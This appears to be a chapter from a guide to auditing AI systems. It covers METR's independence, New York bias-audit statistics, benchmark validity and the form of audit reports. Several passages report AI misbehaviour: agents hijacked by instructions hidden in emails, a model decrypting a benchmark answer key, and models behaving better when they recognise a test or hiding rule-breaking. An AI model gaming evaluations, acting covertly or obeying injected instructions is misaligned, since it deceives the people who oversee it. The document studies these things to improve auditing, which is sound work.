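In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because of METR's ties to the industry, its size and its lack of authority. The article appeared in September, before Anthropic announced that METR's team had started.

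METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges considers these ties the most serious problem, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which are worth money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through other organisations, to investors in Anthropic.

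METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. That may be enough to answer one well-chosen question, but it could not cover a whole company. Gyges also objects, with less emphasis, that Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, and that METR's staff know this.

METR has a partial reply on each point. It has denied claiming to be an auditor or to provide oversight, so some of the criticism applies more to the companies and politicians who treat it as an auditor. It secured around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should pay for more staff. In its November reports, it told readers that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence and that Anthropic's public wording could have been more informative. This is some evidence of independence,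 since an evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have been quieter about both.

But these criticisms were mild. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so METR's willingness to publish a finding that would stop Anthropic from launching a product remains untested.

Gyges is right to reject the comparison with bank examiners, which both Amodei and Anthropic have used, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's role is closer to that of the audit office Bovens describes, which exposes problems for others to act on. However, an audit office usually has a legal right to see the files, while METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment, although the access exceeded METR's expectations.

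The arrangement may still have some value, though Gyges's flat "No" might suggest otherwise. A company that ended METR's access after a critical report would have to explain why, and the publicity could be damaging. The risk of bad publicity is a weak deterrent, however, when a billion-dollar release is at stake. Evaluators under California's proposed Assure Act would be in a stronger position, because a developer presumably could not send them away.

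## Testing the system and measuring the results

An auditor with good access still has to turn each criterion into something they can count. Suppose a criterion for the CV-ranking tool is that it treats men and women fairly. The auditor has five decisions to make, preferably in writing and before anyone sees a result:

1. Name the claim. "Fairly" could mean that the tool selects men and women at similar rates, or that it rejects equally few good candidates of each sex. As the dispute over COMPAS showed, a tool can pass one such test and fail another.
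2. Choose a measure. For the first claim, this could be women's selection rate divided by men's.
3. Draw a sample. The people in it should resemble those the tool will rank in future.
4. Set a threshold, the value at which the tool fails.
5. State the uncertainty, meaning how much the result might have differed by chance.

New York City's Local Law 144 settles the first two decisions for the auditor and sets rules for the third. It does not set a threshold or specify how to handle uncertainty, and these omissions cause most of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

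### Who needs a bias audit in New York

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results before using the tool. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the duty falls on the employer, not the tool's vendor. The vendor can still arrange an audit and let its customers rely on it.

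The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the tool's score counts for 30 percent of a decision and an interview for 40 percent, the employer apparently needs no audit.

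### The formulas and the categories

*§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, gives one formula for tools that select people and another for tools that score them:

- Selection rate = people in a group who move forward ÷ people in that group who applied
- Scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in that group
- Impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

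The auditor calculates these for the sex and race categories on the EEO-1, a federal form on which large employers report their workforce. The form lists two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, and the auditor must also test all fourteen combinations. The audit does not cover age or disability.

Combinations of sex and race can reveal gaps that the broader categories hide. In the city's example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the tool seems to treat the sexes almost equally, with an impact ratio of 0.979 for women, but the ratio is 0.806 for Black men and 0.789 for Native American women.

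That example also shows why an auditor should check that the tables agree. In the race table, 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants moved forward, a rate of 50 percent. The table that combines race and sex lists 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, with rates of 43.9 and 43.2 percent. The rate for all Hispanic applicants can't be higher than the rates for both men and women, and the 13 extra applicants in the race table can't account for its 32 extra selections. If the second table is right, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is about 0.84, not the 0.97 that the city printed.

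The scoring rate has a different weakness, which is that it only measures whether people score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the best men score in the 90s, the best women score in the 60s, and the employer interviews the top 100, every interview goes to a man. The company Holistic AI raised a similar concern about scores that cluster around two peaks, in a comment on New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. An auditor who knows the employer's actual cut-off should also calculate selection rates at that cut-off, since the city's calculations are only a minimum.

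Neither formula measures whether the tool finds good employees. An employer who chose interviewees by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants.

### Historical data, test data and missing data

The audit normally has to use historical data, which the rules define as data from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on other employers' data if it has never used the tool, or if it also gives the auditor its own data. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, such as invented CVs. The summary then has to explain why historical data wasn't used and how the auditor obtained the test data.

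The city has not defined "statistically significant" in this context or set requirements for test data, so auditors have a lot of freedom. For instance, an auditor could write 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. That would be a good test of whether the tool reacts to names, but it would not show whether the tool marks down career breaks, which are more common among women.

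Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculations and reports how many there were. In the city's first example there were 250, or about 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed. A careful auditor would also show how much including them could change the result.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool has screened 620 applicants from three groups.

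| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 | Comparison group |
| B | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0.75 | 0.56 to 1.01 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.62 |

The law does not require the last column. To calculate it, let x be the number selected out of n applicants in the smaller group, and x₀ and n₀ the same figures for group A. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from the impact ratio divided by F to the impact ratio multiplied by F, where

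F = exp(1.96 × √(1/x − 1/n + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀))

For group B, the square root is √(1/45 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400), or 0.152, and F is 1.35. Dividing 0.75 by 1.35 gives 0.56, and multiplying the two gives 1.01.

If the data cover all of last year's applicants, the tool selected group B at exactly three quarters of group A's rate, with no sampling uncertainty. The interval is useful for judging whether the tool tends to favour group A and would probably do so again with similar applicants.

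For group B, the auditor can report a gap that chance could explain, but only barely. Reporting "We found no bias" would be wrong, because the data are also consistent with a tool that selects group B at little more than half of group A's rate. If a second year produced the same numbers, the combined interval would be about 0.61 to 0.93, and chance would be a much less convincing explanation.

The auditor can conclude very little about group C, because two more selections would have brought it level with group A. The evidence of a problem is much weaker than for group B, even though group C's ratio is worse. The auditor should report that there were too few applicants to tell whether the tool is fair to them, not that it is fair. With only 20 people, the auditor could also read all the CVs and look for a reason for each rejection.

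Missing data could change these results too. Suppose 40 more applicants did not state their group, and the tool selected 20 of them. If those 20 all belonged to group A and the other 20 to group B, group B's ratio would fall to 0.61. If the groups were reversed, group B's selection rate would be slightly higher than group A's.

### The rule on very small categories

The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in that category, and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

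Group C makes up 3.2 percent of the sample, so the auditor has to include it. The rule depends on a group's share of the data, but the reliability of its impact ratio depends mostly on the number of people in it. Out of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though an impact ratio of 0.75 for that group would have an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.82.

In the city's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and two of the fourteen combinations contain only four people each. Four is 2.4 percent of 168, so the auditor cannot exclude them. Groups this small also distort the other groups' results, because every group's rate is compared with the highest one. Even if the tool treated everyone alike, there would be about a 53 percent chance that at least one of the two groups had three or more of its four members above the median. In that case,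 a group with an ordinary scoring rate of 50 percent would have an impact ratio of 0.67 or less. To avoid this, an auditor can publish a second set of ratios that compares each group with the largest group or with all other applicants.

### Why four-fifths is not a pass mark

Many readers will compare these ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

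Local Law 144 does not adopt the 0.8 threshold or any other. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require any specific action based on the audit results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking separate discrimination laws. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from those laws.

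The rule of thumb would also be a poor pass mark for statistical reasons. If the tool had selected three more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, though the tool would have been almost the same. To show with 95 percent confidence that a true ratio of 0.75 was below 0.80, an auditor would need about 21 times as many applicants as in the example.

The federal rule may soon disappear. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines effective January 2027. The firm notes that the statute still allows disparate-impact claims.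 If a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business.

New York's Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1 form. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted on 8 December to end that reporting requirement. The law refers to categories employers are "required" to report, and it is unclear what that reference would mean if employers no longer had to report any. The city could remove the doubt by listing the categories itself. The law's formulas would not be affected, because they are in the city's own rules.

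### What pooled data can hide

Pooling several employers' data produces larger samples and narrower intervals, and for a small employer it may be the only way to learn anything. But the pooled ratio is an average across employers and may not match the ratio at any one of them.

Suppose one employer's version of a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A (30 percent) and 15 of 100 from group B (15 percent), for an impact ratio of 0.50. The auditor pools these results with data from other employers, where the tool selected 900 of 3,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,500 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.97. All the employers can publish that figure, including the one whose tool selects group B at half the rate of group A.

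Pooling data across employers can also create a gap between groups that no single employer has. For example, a warehouse selects 60 percent of applicants from each group, and a law firm selects 10 percent from each. If 900 members of group A apply to the warehouse and 100 to the law firm, while 100 members of group B apply to the warehouse and 900 to the law firm, the pooled selection rates are 55 percent for group A and 15 percent for group B. The impact ratio is 0.27, even though each employer selected both groups at the same rate.

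The city allows both kinds of pooling, even when the employers were hiring for different types of job. An auditor who pools data should therefore publish the ratios for each employer and type of job where the numbers are large enough, under code names if necessary. If an employer's own result differs sharply from the pooled one, the auditor should at least tell that employer.

### When a model test measures something else

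Bias auditors in New York count decisions about real applicants. Auditors of general-purpose models usually have to rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that stands in for something harder to observe, such as skill at programming. A benchmark is valid to the extent that its score supports the claims people base on it.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had people who maintain some of those projects review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the reviewers' decisions. The score therefore supports the claim "the fix passes the tests" much better than the claim "the fix is good enough to use".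 (The models did not get a chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.)

A benchmark can also underrate a model. OpenAI examined 138 of the same 500 problems, chosen because one of its models often failed them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of these had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description, such as tests that rejected working fixes. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because these problems were the most likely to be faulty.

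Auditors can catch some invalid tests by trying them on a system that should fail. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on a set of airline customer-service tasks, because doing nothing was the right response to some requests. An agent that scored 45 percent on that test would be only 7 percentage points ahead of one that did nothing.

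Published benchmarks often omit uncertainty estimates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. If a model solves 80 percent of 500 problems, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so another model's score of 82 percent is weak evidence that the other model is better.

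The auditor's report should state the narrow claim the test supports, then give the reasons for extending it to the broader claim. It should also include a trivial system's score on the test and what the auditor found by reading a random sample of passes and failures by hand.

### How hard the tester tried

A model may fail a test of a dangerous ability only because the tester did not find the right approach. Tests of safeguards have the same problem, since a weak attack makes a safeguard look more effective than it is.

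*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the US AI Safety Institute, shows how much test results can depend on which attacks testers use and how often they repeat them. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After specialists developed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. When the testers repeated a set of attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

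A small failure rate can be misleading when attackers can try repeatedly. If an attack works 2 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An accurate report could therefore say that the model blocks 98 percent of attacks or that it fails against most persistent attackers.

A report should describe the effort behind each result: the testers' skills and hours, the number of attempts per task, the computing budget, the tools the model could use, and whether its safeguards were switched off. It should also include a graph of success against effort. If success was still rising when the money ran out, the result is a minimum for what the model can do. An auditor can fairly report that the model failed to do a task in 40 hours of expert testing, but usually not that it cannot do the task.

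### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Auditors call this contamination, and it means that a high score can reflect memory instead of ability.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could identify the file containing a software bug from a description of the bug, without seeing the project's code. The best result was 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 53 percent on problems from projects outside the benchmark. Some files are easy to guess from the description, but that would not readily explain the difference. OpenAI's 2026 review also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

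A model with internet access can find the answers to a test while taking it. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes two cases, out of 1,266 questions, in which Anthropic's model suspected it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. Two cases barely change the score, but they show that encrypting the answers no longer protects them enough.

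The best way to avoid testing a model on questions it saw in training is to write new ones and keep them private. If that costs too much, the auditor can compare scores on questions published before and after the model's training data ends, or change the names and numbers in old questions. The report should state when the questions became public, what the developer did to remove them from the training data, and the scores on new and old questions side by side. If the auditor could not check whether the questions were in the training data, the report should state this next to the score.

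### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The human comparison group reached 92 percent. The models date from early 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

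*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make the model more aware of being tested, and more common when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the tests.

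Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Auditors can reduce this problem by building tests from records of real use and checking the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs and mentions being tested in 400 others. The misbehaviour rate is 1 percent overall, but 1.7 percent in the 600 runs where the model doesn't mention a test. The auditor should publish both figures and warn that neither is necessarily the rate in real use, because the 400 runs may have involved easier or less tempting situations, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

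An auditor with access to the model's internals can try to suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If the auditor can only query the model, they should limit their conclusions to how it behaved under test conditions. Where the developer and privacy law allow access, logs of real use are the most direct check on whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

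## Reaching a conclusion and reporting it

After the tests, the hospital's board wants to know whether it can rely on the triage tool. Suppose the developer has stated that the tool met the agreed 95 percent criterion in every age group in 2026. The auditor finds that the tool put 2,300 of the 2,400 patients who later needed intensive care, or 96 percent, in the two most urgent levels. Among the 720 of these patients who were over 75, it did so for only 655, or 91 percent, which is too far below the target to be due to chance.

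### Weighing the evidence

ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general assurance standard, requires the auditor to consider all relevant evidence, including anything that contradicts the developer's statement. If two sources conflict, the auditor has to do more work to resolve the conflict. For example, if the developer's logs show no outages but several nurses remember the tool freezing on busy nights, the auditor could check the hospital's network records before deciding which account to believe.

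The auditor must also ask the developer to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. A dishonest developer could still sign, but if the developer refuses, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

The auditor next decides whether the shortfall for older patients is material. Accountants call an error material if it could reasonably change a decision by someone who relies on the report. For company accounts, they often start from a rough percentage of profit. AI audits have no equivalent, so the auditor has to consider what the board would do differently. The tool missed 65 of the patients over 75, when the criterion allowed 36. A board that knew this might tell nurses to recheck every older patient whom the tool ranked low, so the shortfall is material.

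A single lapse can also be material. If one of 50 software updates lacked a manager's approval, the auditor could normally treat it as trivial, but not if that update made the tool worse for older patients. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to keep a list of uncorrected errors, apart from clearly trivial ones, and to judge them together as well as separately. Ten late incident reports might be material together even if none would be on its own. An Illinois auditor could use the same method to decide whether a frontier developer had "substantially complied".

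### Choosing the form of the conclusion

ISAE 3000 has four forms of conclusion.

| Form | When the auditor uses it | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The auditor has enough evidence and no material problem | The tool met the criterion in every age group |
| Qualified | A material error, or a gap in the evidence, affects only part of the subject | The tool met the criterion "except for" patients over 75 |
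| Adverse | Material errors are so widespread that an exception would be misleading | The tool missed the criterion in most age groups |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the gap could affect the whole conclusion | The hospital had deleted most of the logs |

The wording also depends on the level of assurance. If the auditor had found no problem, the key sentence might be:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its tool met the accuracy criterion in 2026 is correct in all material respects."
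- Limited assurance: "In the work described below, we found nothing that causes us to believe the developer's statement is materially wrong."

At either level of assurance, the report has to identify the criteria, summarise the work, describe any significant limitations of the measurements, and state which independence rules the auditor follows. A limited assurance report must also warn that the auditor did less work and obtained substantially less assurance than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The South African audit regulator (IRBA)'s *Illustrative assurance practitioner's report on selected key performance indicators* describes a limited assurance engagement as "substantially less in scope". Readers can easily overlook the warning if it comes several pages after the conclusion.

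The auditor can give separate conclusions on different subjects, such as reasonable assurance on accuracy and limited assurance on cybersecurity. Recommendations must be clearly separate from the conclusion so that they don't make a bad result seem less serious.

A developer cannot usually get a clean conclusion just by admitting a failure. If it had reported the 91 percent in its statement, the statement would have been accurate, but the tool would still have missed the criterion. ISAE 3000 normally requires a qualified or adverse conclusion about the tool in this situation. If the contract specifically requires a conclusion about the statement instead, the auditor can approve the statement but must draw attention to the failure.

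### Letting the developer correct the facts

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. In practice, the auditor can send the company draft findings, ask for evidence with each proposed correction, and keep a record of what changed.

Suppose the triage developer replies that 15 of the 65 missed patients arrived by helicopter and went straight to a doctor. The software ranked them low by default because nobody had entered their vital signs. It is fair to exclude them, but the auditor should also find and exclude any helicopter patients among the 655 the tool apparently ranked correctly. If there were five, the corrected result is 650 out of 700, or 92.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 91.0 to 94.8). The figure is better, but the tool still missed the criterion.

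If the developer asks the auditor to replace "missed the criterion" with "came close to the criterion", the auditor should refuse. The developer can argue in a published reply that the result was close.

### The audits of large online platforms

The largest set of public examples comes from the yearly audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which apply to online platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population use each month. The platforms' algorithms are only part of what the audits cover, along with matters such as illegal content and the protection of children. But the audits show what happens when many auditors have to use the same forms of conclusion.

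The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, reproduced by Eurlexa, "positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not substantively affect the conclusion. "Negative" means the platform did not comply. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an auditor whose opinion is anything other than "positive" must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

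One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If no conclusion is negative but at least one is positive with comments, the overall opinion is positive with comments. The overall opinion is fully positive only if the conclusion on every obligation is positive without comments. The table gives the overall opinions from the first two rounds.

| Round | Services with published audits | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative |
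|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | 19 | 0 | 1 (Wikipedia) | 18 |
| Second, late 2025 | 23 | 1 (Stripchat, an adult site) | 1 (Snapchat) | 19 |

The first-round counts come from Compact's *From regulation to reality*, and the second-round opinions come from the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG lists Facebook and Instagram separately, which accounts for the other two services in the second round. Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the adult site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

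Most of the individual conclusions behind these negative opinions were favourable. According to KPMG (2026), the share of negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent between the two rounds, while the share of fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. Google reports that its auditor, EY, examined 352 obligations across five services in the second round and found that Google had complied with 331, or 94 percent.

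Google's services had about 70 obligations each. If a service has a 94 percent chance of meeting each obligation independently, its chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.94^70, or about 1.3 percent. Even at 99 percent per obligation, the chance is about 50 percent.

This strictness prevents a platform from making up for failing to protect children by filing its paperwork correctly, which it could do if auditors averaged the results. But when almost every platform gets the same overall opinion, readers learn very little from it about which ones are worse. The results for each obligation are much more useful, particularly if they show how serious a failure was. The Google Play audit in Google (2025), for example, distinguishes partial compliance from non-compliance and marks the partial failures that Google has since fixed. The law's "negative" covers both what accountants call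 qualified conclusions and what they call adverse ones.

The third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a public library that lets readers search the audits, the platforms' risk assessments and their replies to auditors, with page references. This should make companies and years easier to compare.

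The audits will soon cover ChatGPT as well. The Commission added it to the list in August 2026 as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Audit reports for the first 19 services were due about sixteen months after designation. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's would be due around the end of 2027.

### Do different auditors reach the same conclusions?

KPMG (2025) found that the first-round reports generally had the same structure. The auditors' judgements seem to have been less uniform. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was more critical than other audit firms. Some of its unfavourable findings concerned obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

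This is weak evidence that FTI had stricter standards, because X may simply have complied less well than other platforms. A proper test would have two firms independently audit the same platform for the same period. The change of auditor is worrying either way. A company that can replace a critical auditor has less reason to carry out that auditor's recommendations, and other auditors will have noticed what happened to FTI.

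The benchmarks are another source of inconsistency. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) draws attention to compliance benchmarks that the platforms defined themselves. As with the Illinois frameworks, a platform that promises little can do as well in an audit as one that promises a lot, unless the auditor objects to the benchmark. Readers therefore need to see the benchmark next to the result.

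### A prototype for grading AI systems

Kim and colleagues' assurance prototype comes with criteria of its own, so that different auditors can use the same ones. It has four components:

- A responsibility matrix shows how far each of six groups, including leaders, developers, end users and affected communities, should be involved at each stage of a system's life.
- An interview protocol has questions for each group, covering everything from why the organisation wants the system to how it monitors it.
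- A maturity matrix describes good and bad practice at each stage. The auditor rates the process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
- A report template sets out the results and recommendations, which the auditor can take from the next level of the maturity matrix.

The whole system then gets one of four grades. Grade 1 means the auditor did not have enough access to judge it, much like an accountant's disclaimer. Grade 2 means the auditor had enough access and found practices below the industry's baseline. Grade 3 means the system meets the baseline but without evidence of best practice, and grade 4 means it meets best practice too. Unlike a simple pass or fail, this scale distinguishes systems the auditor could not judge from those found to be below the baseline.

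The researchers first interviewed four people who had worked on the document-tagging tool, which the company had abandoned. After revising the questions, they interviewed seven people involved in the housing-allocation tool, which was still in testing.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would probably have missed. Managers had wanted the tagging tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew about earlier decisions.

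Most of the six outside experts thought the prototype was comprehensive and easy to learn, but they were less sure that auditors would apply it consistently. Three thought differences in auditors' skills or judgement could lead to errors, one found it too high-level, and another thought it fitted general-purpose AI less well. One user of the housing tool struggled with questions that were far from their normal work. An expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

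None of this shows that the grades are reliable. The experts had seen only a ten-minute presentation. In the trials, the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they hardly tested the half of the method that concerns outcomes. They also did not have two teams grade the same system separately. (PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the research centre that funded the work.)

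### When a reviewer disagrees with the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an outsider can accept a company's conclusion but reject its argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

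Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 percent.

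Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it warned that following up only on worrying answers could bias the result. The triage auditor would make the same mistake by removing helicopter patients only when the tool had missed them.

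METR also disputed Anthropic's assumption that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to show that the risk was low. Research could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments while humans only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with the overall conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any key field. Its review gave each main claim separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement with the claim. Other auditors should do the same, because a single grade would have hidden either METR's agreement about the risk or its criticism of the survey.

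METR also handled corrections well. It published one review of the report as received and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both meant that Anthropic could get credit for fixing the miscounted answer while the mistake stayed on the record.

Anthropic had the right to veto both the May review and an October review of another part of its August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic made no redactions to either review. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may be more cautious from the start, and a list of later changes would not reveal that caution.

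In its November review of the August report, METR again accepted that the risk was low, but doubted Anthropic's public claim that the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached the company's early warning threshold. A commentary on the August report, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes Anthropic's definition of the threshold, "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", while METR's figure from one private indicator was 1.97.

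Nobody can measure the speed of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers would reasonably take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold, so the wording mattered. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The two judgements are compatible because the review concerned the July models and Cotra was writing after METR's assessment of the position in October.

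### What a public report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. ISAE 3000 and Article 37 add details such as the criteria, the auditor's identity and the period covered. METR's reviews show that it also helps to explain what the company could change or remove. A usable public report on the triage tool would need at least these items.

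| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The tool met the accuracy criterion in 2026, except for patients over 75 |
| Subject and period | Version 4.2 at one hospital, January to December 2026 |
| Auditor and payment | The auditor's name; the hospital chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee; no other work for the hospital or the developer |
| Criteria and their authors | At least 95 percent in every age group, agreed in advance by the hospital, the developer and two emergency doctors |
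| Level of assurance | Reasonable for accuracy, limited for cybersecurity |
| Work and access | Recalculated results from all the logs and interviewed 12 nurses; the developer refused access to the training data |
| Results | 92.9 percent for patients over 75 (95 percent interval 91.0 to 94.8), with figures for every other age group |
| Limitations | Without the training data, the auditor could not find out why the tool missed older patients |
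| Changes after the draft | Removed 20 helicopter patients at the developer's request or after a related check; conclusion unchanged |
| Redactions | Two passages on security weaknesses, neither important to the conclusion |
| Recommendations | Nurses to recheck older patients with low rankings from now on; developer to correct the fault by 1 June 2027 |
| Validity | Applies only to version 4.2 and the hospital's current procedures |
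| Signature and date | The lead auditor's name, and the date of the report |

An audit report should start with its conclusion, because many readers will stop there. Companies are probably most likely to leave out any access they refused and any changes made after the draft, so the auditor should secure the right to publish both in the contract.

Some evidence will have to stay confidential, but confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding it from regulators than from the public. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can remove confidential material from the public version of a report, but it must give regulators the complete report and explain why it removed the material. In Illinois, by contrast, the state gets the redacted copy.

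The auditor should also state whether the redactions affect the conclusion. METR did this in one sentence at the start of its report on four AI companies. When a company removes most of the best evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the auditor should warn readers beside the conclusion.

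## Keeping an audit valid as the system changes

Suppose an auditor tests the CV-ranking tool in January, and the developer replaces it with a new version on 1 April. The January report is still correct about the old version, but if the employer screens applicants at an even rate all year, it will screen 75 percent of them with the unaudited version.

### Why a conclusion expires

A new model is the most obvious reason for an audit to go out of date, but the software around the model can change too. For example, the hospital might introduce an intake form that stores a patient's pulse in a field the triage tool doesn't read. Users' habits may also change, for instance if nurses gradually stop rechecking low-ranked patients.

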